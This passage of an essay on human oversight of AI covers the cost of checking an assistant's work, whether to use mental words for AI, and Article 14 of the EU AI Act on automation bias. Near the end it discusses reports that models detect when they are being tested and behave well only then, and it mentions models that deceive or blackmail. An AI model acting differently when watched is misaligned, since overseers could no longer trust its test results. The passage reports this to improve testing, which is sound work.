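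Suppose a company uses an assistant to turn suppliers' invoices into payment instructions. A full check of one instruction takes an employee ten minutes and costs $10. An ordinary error, such as charging the wrong department, costs $200 to sort out. If the check catches every error (d = 1), it is worth making only when more than 5% of the instructions contain an error, since 0.05 × $200 = $10.

| Errors | Expected loss without a check | Is a $10 check worth it? |
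|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors in 10% of instructions | $20 | Yes |
| Ordinary errors in 1% | $2 | No |
| Ordinary errors in 1%, plus severe errors in 0.1% | $52 | Yes |

If a better model reduces the error rate from 10% to 1%, the company should stop making the full check. But if one instruction in a thousand also sends $50,000 to the wrong account, and the company cannot get the money back, these severe errors add 0.001 × $50,000 = $50 to the expected loss per instruction. The company should then keep the full check. Skipping it would save money only if severe errors were rarer than one in 6,250.

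If an assistant makes a severe error once in a thousand instructions, an employee who gives it 300 instructions has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing none. She could reasonably conclude that the assistant is usually right, but she would have very little evidence about whether it makes a disastrous mistake once in a thousand times. A good record can therefore make people careless about checking for rare, severe errors.

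A partial check would be better for the company than checking everything or nothing. Comparing the account number and the amount with the invoice takes the employee one minute, costs $1, and may catch nearly all the severe errors. The other nine minutes of a full check would then cost $9 and save only about $2.

The quality of the check also matters. Suppose the employee skims each instruction and catches every ordinary error but only a tenth of the severe ones. The check then saves $2 + $5 = $7, which is less than it costs. The experiments with planted errors suggest that d may often be low. It may also fall as models improve, if the remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

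The calculation leaves out the value of practice. Lee and colleagues warn that people who check only when the stakes are high may lose the skill they need for those occasions. A company might therefore have its employees check some routine work even when the expected savings don't cover the cost of checking.

Incentives also matter. The sales representative who had to meet a quota would have to spend their own time on a check, while an employer or customer might bear most of the harm from an error. Someone in that position can know how often the model is wrong and still have good selfish reasons not to check. Persuading them that the model knows nothing would not remove the pressure to meet the quota.

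## Proposals to change the language and the rules for human oversight

Critics who say that talk of AI "knowing" things makes people check its work carelessly want people to describe AI differently. European lawmakers have instead created a legal duty concerning over-reliance on AI.

### Wishful mnemonics

The objection to mental words in AI is half a century old. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he ought to prove, and may fool himself more than anyone else. McDermott advised him to name it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

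*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes another of McDermott's examples. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If a programmer changes the second name to G1073 throughout, the program runs as before, because the English words meant something only to the people who read the code. But IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) looks much less like knowledge about happiness.

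Language models do better on McDermott's test than the programs of 1976 did. A model receives its text as arbitrary numbers, so it has to learn how they relate to one another without help from suggestive names. McDermott also allowed that a researcher might show that G0034 does carry out part of understanding. He treated such claims as unproven until someone produced evidence, which is milder than calling them category errors.

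Tests can have wishful names too. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs outscored people on tests like this, journalists wrote headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". But the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and programs could often do well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Mitchell argues that even if specialists use such terms only as shorthand, the terms mislead the public and can unconsciously affect how specialists think about their own systems. That is a good reason to say what a test involves, but a weaker reason to give up the word "reading" permanently, since a later system might have the full skill.

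### Proposed rewordings

Some writers have recently proposed dropping mental words regardless of the evidence. In the Tech Policy Press article *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to "think" and "understand", and to saying that someone "asked" a chatbot something or that it "told" them the answer. They even object to "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, who work for EPIC, an American privacy group, similarly advise against words that imply understanding, feeling or moral responsibility.

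Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws use verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for what systems do, and reserve "decide" for people and institutions. *AnthroScore* (2024) introduces a way to measure language that describes technology in human terms, and offers advice for researchers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* collects further suggestions.

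| Instead of | Write | Suggested in |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot changed its mind" | "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" | Williams and Tobin-Miyaji |
| "Good at" a task | "Good for" a task | Bender and Inie |
| "The model struggles with X" | "The model's performance is poor in X setting" | *AnthroScore* |
| "AI verifies identity" | A named contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, with its developer, training data and thresholds stated | Brookings |
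| "The AI system knows the answer" | "The AI system's output contains that answer" | *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* |
| "Reasoning traces" | "Intermediate computations" | *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* |

The Brookings rewordings add information. If a government orders a system that can "see an apple", it may later disagree with the supplier about whether the system works in poor light. A better contract states the image conditions, the required accuracy and the tolerable errors. Brookings also says that AI systems have no understanding, but its drafting advice doesn't depend on this claim. For example, a law about lending should name the bank responsible for a refusal, even when a human loan officer understands the application.

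Other rewordings lose information. The phrase "produced inconsistent outputs" describes the agent that replaced "Sunday" with "Monday" after running a program to convert the time of the Moon landing, but it also describes a chatbot that gives a different day at random each time, and an overseer would want to know which had happened. Likewise, "the output contains that answer" describes one occasion, while "the system knows the answer" suggests that it would also answer correctly if someone rephrased the question. A more useful replacement would give the evidence, for example that the system answered correctly in 97 of 100 phrasings. This takes longer to write, but a test report should include it.

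Developers could also edit the systems' output. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists ways to do this, such as cutting "Yes, I understand the problem" from the start of an answer. The user loses nothing from that cut. The paper also lists removing remarks about a system's own abilities, including disclosures such as "I am not designed to diagnose". A patient might need that warning, which could be kept without the "I" by writing "This system is not designed to diagnose".

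The main weakness of these proposals is the lack of evidence that new wording makes people check more. In the experiments described earlier, including one by Bender, Inie and other researchers, changing only the words had little or no effect. Wording may, however, affect whom people hold responsible for harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites research by Petersen and Almor, who found that people divide responsibility between an AI system and its creators differently depending on whether the system is presented as an agent or as an instrument.

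Some researchers who worry about human-like language don't want to ban it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts mental terms as useful shorthand if writers make clear how much they mean by them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms were becoming more common. They are more concerned about the assumptions behind the terms, which researchers could still hold after changing their wording. Two examples are that models must reason in natural language and that tests made for people are the right tests for models.

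### How often writers use human-like language

Bender and Inie say that human-like language "permeates" public discussion of AI, but how true this is depends on what one counts as human-like. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University searched news writing from around the world for language that humanises AI and were surprised to find that it was not typical, News From The States reported in January 2026. In context, even a verb such as "learns" did not always present AI as a person. Similarly, writing that an oven "needs" ten minutes to heat up does not imply that it has desires.

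*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reaches a similar conclusion from 18,032 articles that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Descriptions that attributed human-like cognition to models were present but not dominant, and varied more between outlets than between regions.

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, seem to disagree. They found some human-like description of AI in 88% of news articles, and in 74% of the abstracts from a leading conference on language technology. But an article counts towards their total if it contains a single example. Suppose an article mentions AI 20 times, and each mention independently has a 10% chance of being human-like. The chance of at least one example is then

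1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

So human-like language could appear in nearly 90% of articles even if writers avoided it in 90% of their mentions of AI. If that is roughly right, replacing the verbs would change only a small part of what people read about AI, although one striking headline may influence readers more than many dull sentences.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead addresses over-reliance through oversight rules that apply whether or not an AI system knows anything. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible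 tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, known in the law as automation bias.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Its requirements were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them came into force six days earlier. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in education or asylum cases, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on training, so companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that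 staff know enough about it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think Article 14 is probably the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they find several problems with it. It requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, and a provider might think a paragraph in the manual is enough. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually make automation bias less likely.

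The duty also falls on the provider, when it should fall at least partly on the employer who uses the system. The provider controls the design of the screen and the instructions, but the employer decides how many cases an overseer must handle in a day. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty can plausibly be read into it.

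Proving a violation would be hard, because a single bad decision is rarely enough to establish automation bias. The overseer may have considered the output carefully and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the records of many decisions, including their timestamps. If an overseer approved 200 recommendations in ten minutes, she spent an average of three seconds on each and can hardly have evaluated them.

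People may also disagree about which decision was right. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, an AI system selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider says the selection rate for any minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this list may have relied on the system too much, or may have judged a difference of one person not unfair.

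### Checks that do not depend on vocabulary

Organisations can require better checks without waiting for the law or settling what "know" means. For example, they could require people to record their own answer before seeing the system's. People may still abandon a right answer, as the experiment on the populations of countries showed. But that experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether answering first helped.

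Lin describes a more encouraging follow-up diagnostic trial in which the physician and the model made separate assessments, though the model's own skill may explain much of the gain in accuracy. An employer that records first answers can also count later how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

Systems could also show how uncertain their answers are. Physicians who saw traffic-light ratings did better in the second trial described earlier, but such signals help only if they tend to appear where the errors are. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the system flags 20 answers as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. Someone who carefully checks only the flagged answers can catch 80% of the errors with a fifth of the work. The other two errors may become harder to catch because unflagged answers look safe. A signal unrelated to error, like the contradictions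 in Theta's answers, is worse because it directs attention to the wrong places.

Checking against an independent source does not rely on what the system reports about itself. For example, a lawyer can look for a case in a court database. Article 14 requires a check of this kind for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

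Two people are a much better check than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But suppose 10% of false matches involve lookalikes who would fool anyone, and each person also confirms one in nine of the rest. Each still confirms 20% overall, but the share that both confirm is now

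0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%.

A second look at the same photograph cannot help with the lookalikes. A travel record showing that the suspect was abroad could.

The strictest check is a machine-checked proof. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote it or whether the author understood it. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the check takes little effort once the proof is in the right form, and d, the probability of catching a faulty step, is close to 1.

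However, the program checks only the statement someone gave it. Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal can leave an account below zero, and a programmer represents balances with Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that every balance stays at zero or above, even though a customer with $3 can withdraw $5. A person still has to check that the statement means what the bank intended. For much everyday work, such as advising a tenant about a lease, nobody has a formal statement to prove.

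### The risk of underrating a system

People who are wary of AI can also wrongly reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to do this. The law mentions only automation bias, so a provider might protect itself by encouraging overseers to distrust its system. This would harm the organisation that uses the system and the people who receive worse decisions.

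Avoiding mental words could have a similar effect if people conclude that a system without understanding must also be weak. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji come close to this conclusion when they write that AI "is not nearly as capable as the industry claims" and cite a report that 95% of companies' AI pilots produced no return on investment. But a company can fail to profit from a capable system, and a system that understands nothing might still be very capable. GPT-6 Astra would have solved the same physics problems however people described it. An overseer who expected little of such a system might give it access to things it could damage.

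Bender and Inie advise people to say what a model is "good for", meaning what it does for its users, instead of discussing its capabilities. This creates a similar difficulty, because a model might be able to get round a security restriction even if nobody uses it for that. An overseer needs to know about this ability, and it is more natural to say that the model is good *at* getting round restrictions.

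Mental words can also express a warning briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported signs that their models can detect when they are being tested. A model that can do this could behave well only during tests, pass all of them, and still be dangerous. "The model knows when it is being tested" conveys this warning to people who have never read a technical report. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji object to headlines that say models "deceive" or "blackmail", because such words suggest intention. If editors simply removed these words, readers might miss a real danger.

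Defenders of plain language can reply that a functional description gives the same warning: "The model breaks rules less often when its input contains signs of a test." This is hardly longer, and researchers can also see from it that they should remove the signs and test the model again. If a model took a forbidden action in 1% of runs when the task was labelled as a test, and in 8% when the same task looked like real work, researchers would have reason for alarm whatever they thought about machine knowledge.

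The functional description is good enough for the signs of a test that researchers have tried. Saying that the model "knows" it is being tested leads people to expect that it will also react to signs nobody planned, such as an inbox with only three emails or invoices that are all for round amounts. That expectation may be wrong, and researchers can check it by varying the signs. If the model reacts only to the label "test", saying that it knows about the test exaggerates what it can do.

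If the model does react to unplanned signs, the critic can add this reaction to the functional description. The longer description then predicts nearly everything an overseer would expect from the sentence "the model knows when it is being tested." An interpretationist would say that both now describe the same fact. Goddu and colleagues would disagree, but both sides would have the same reason to test the model without giving it signs that it is being tested.
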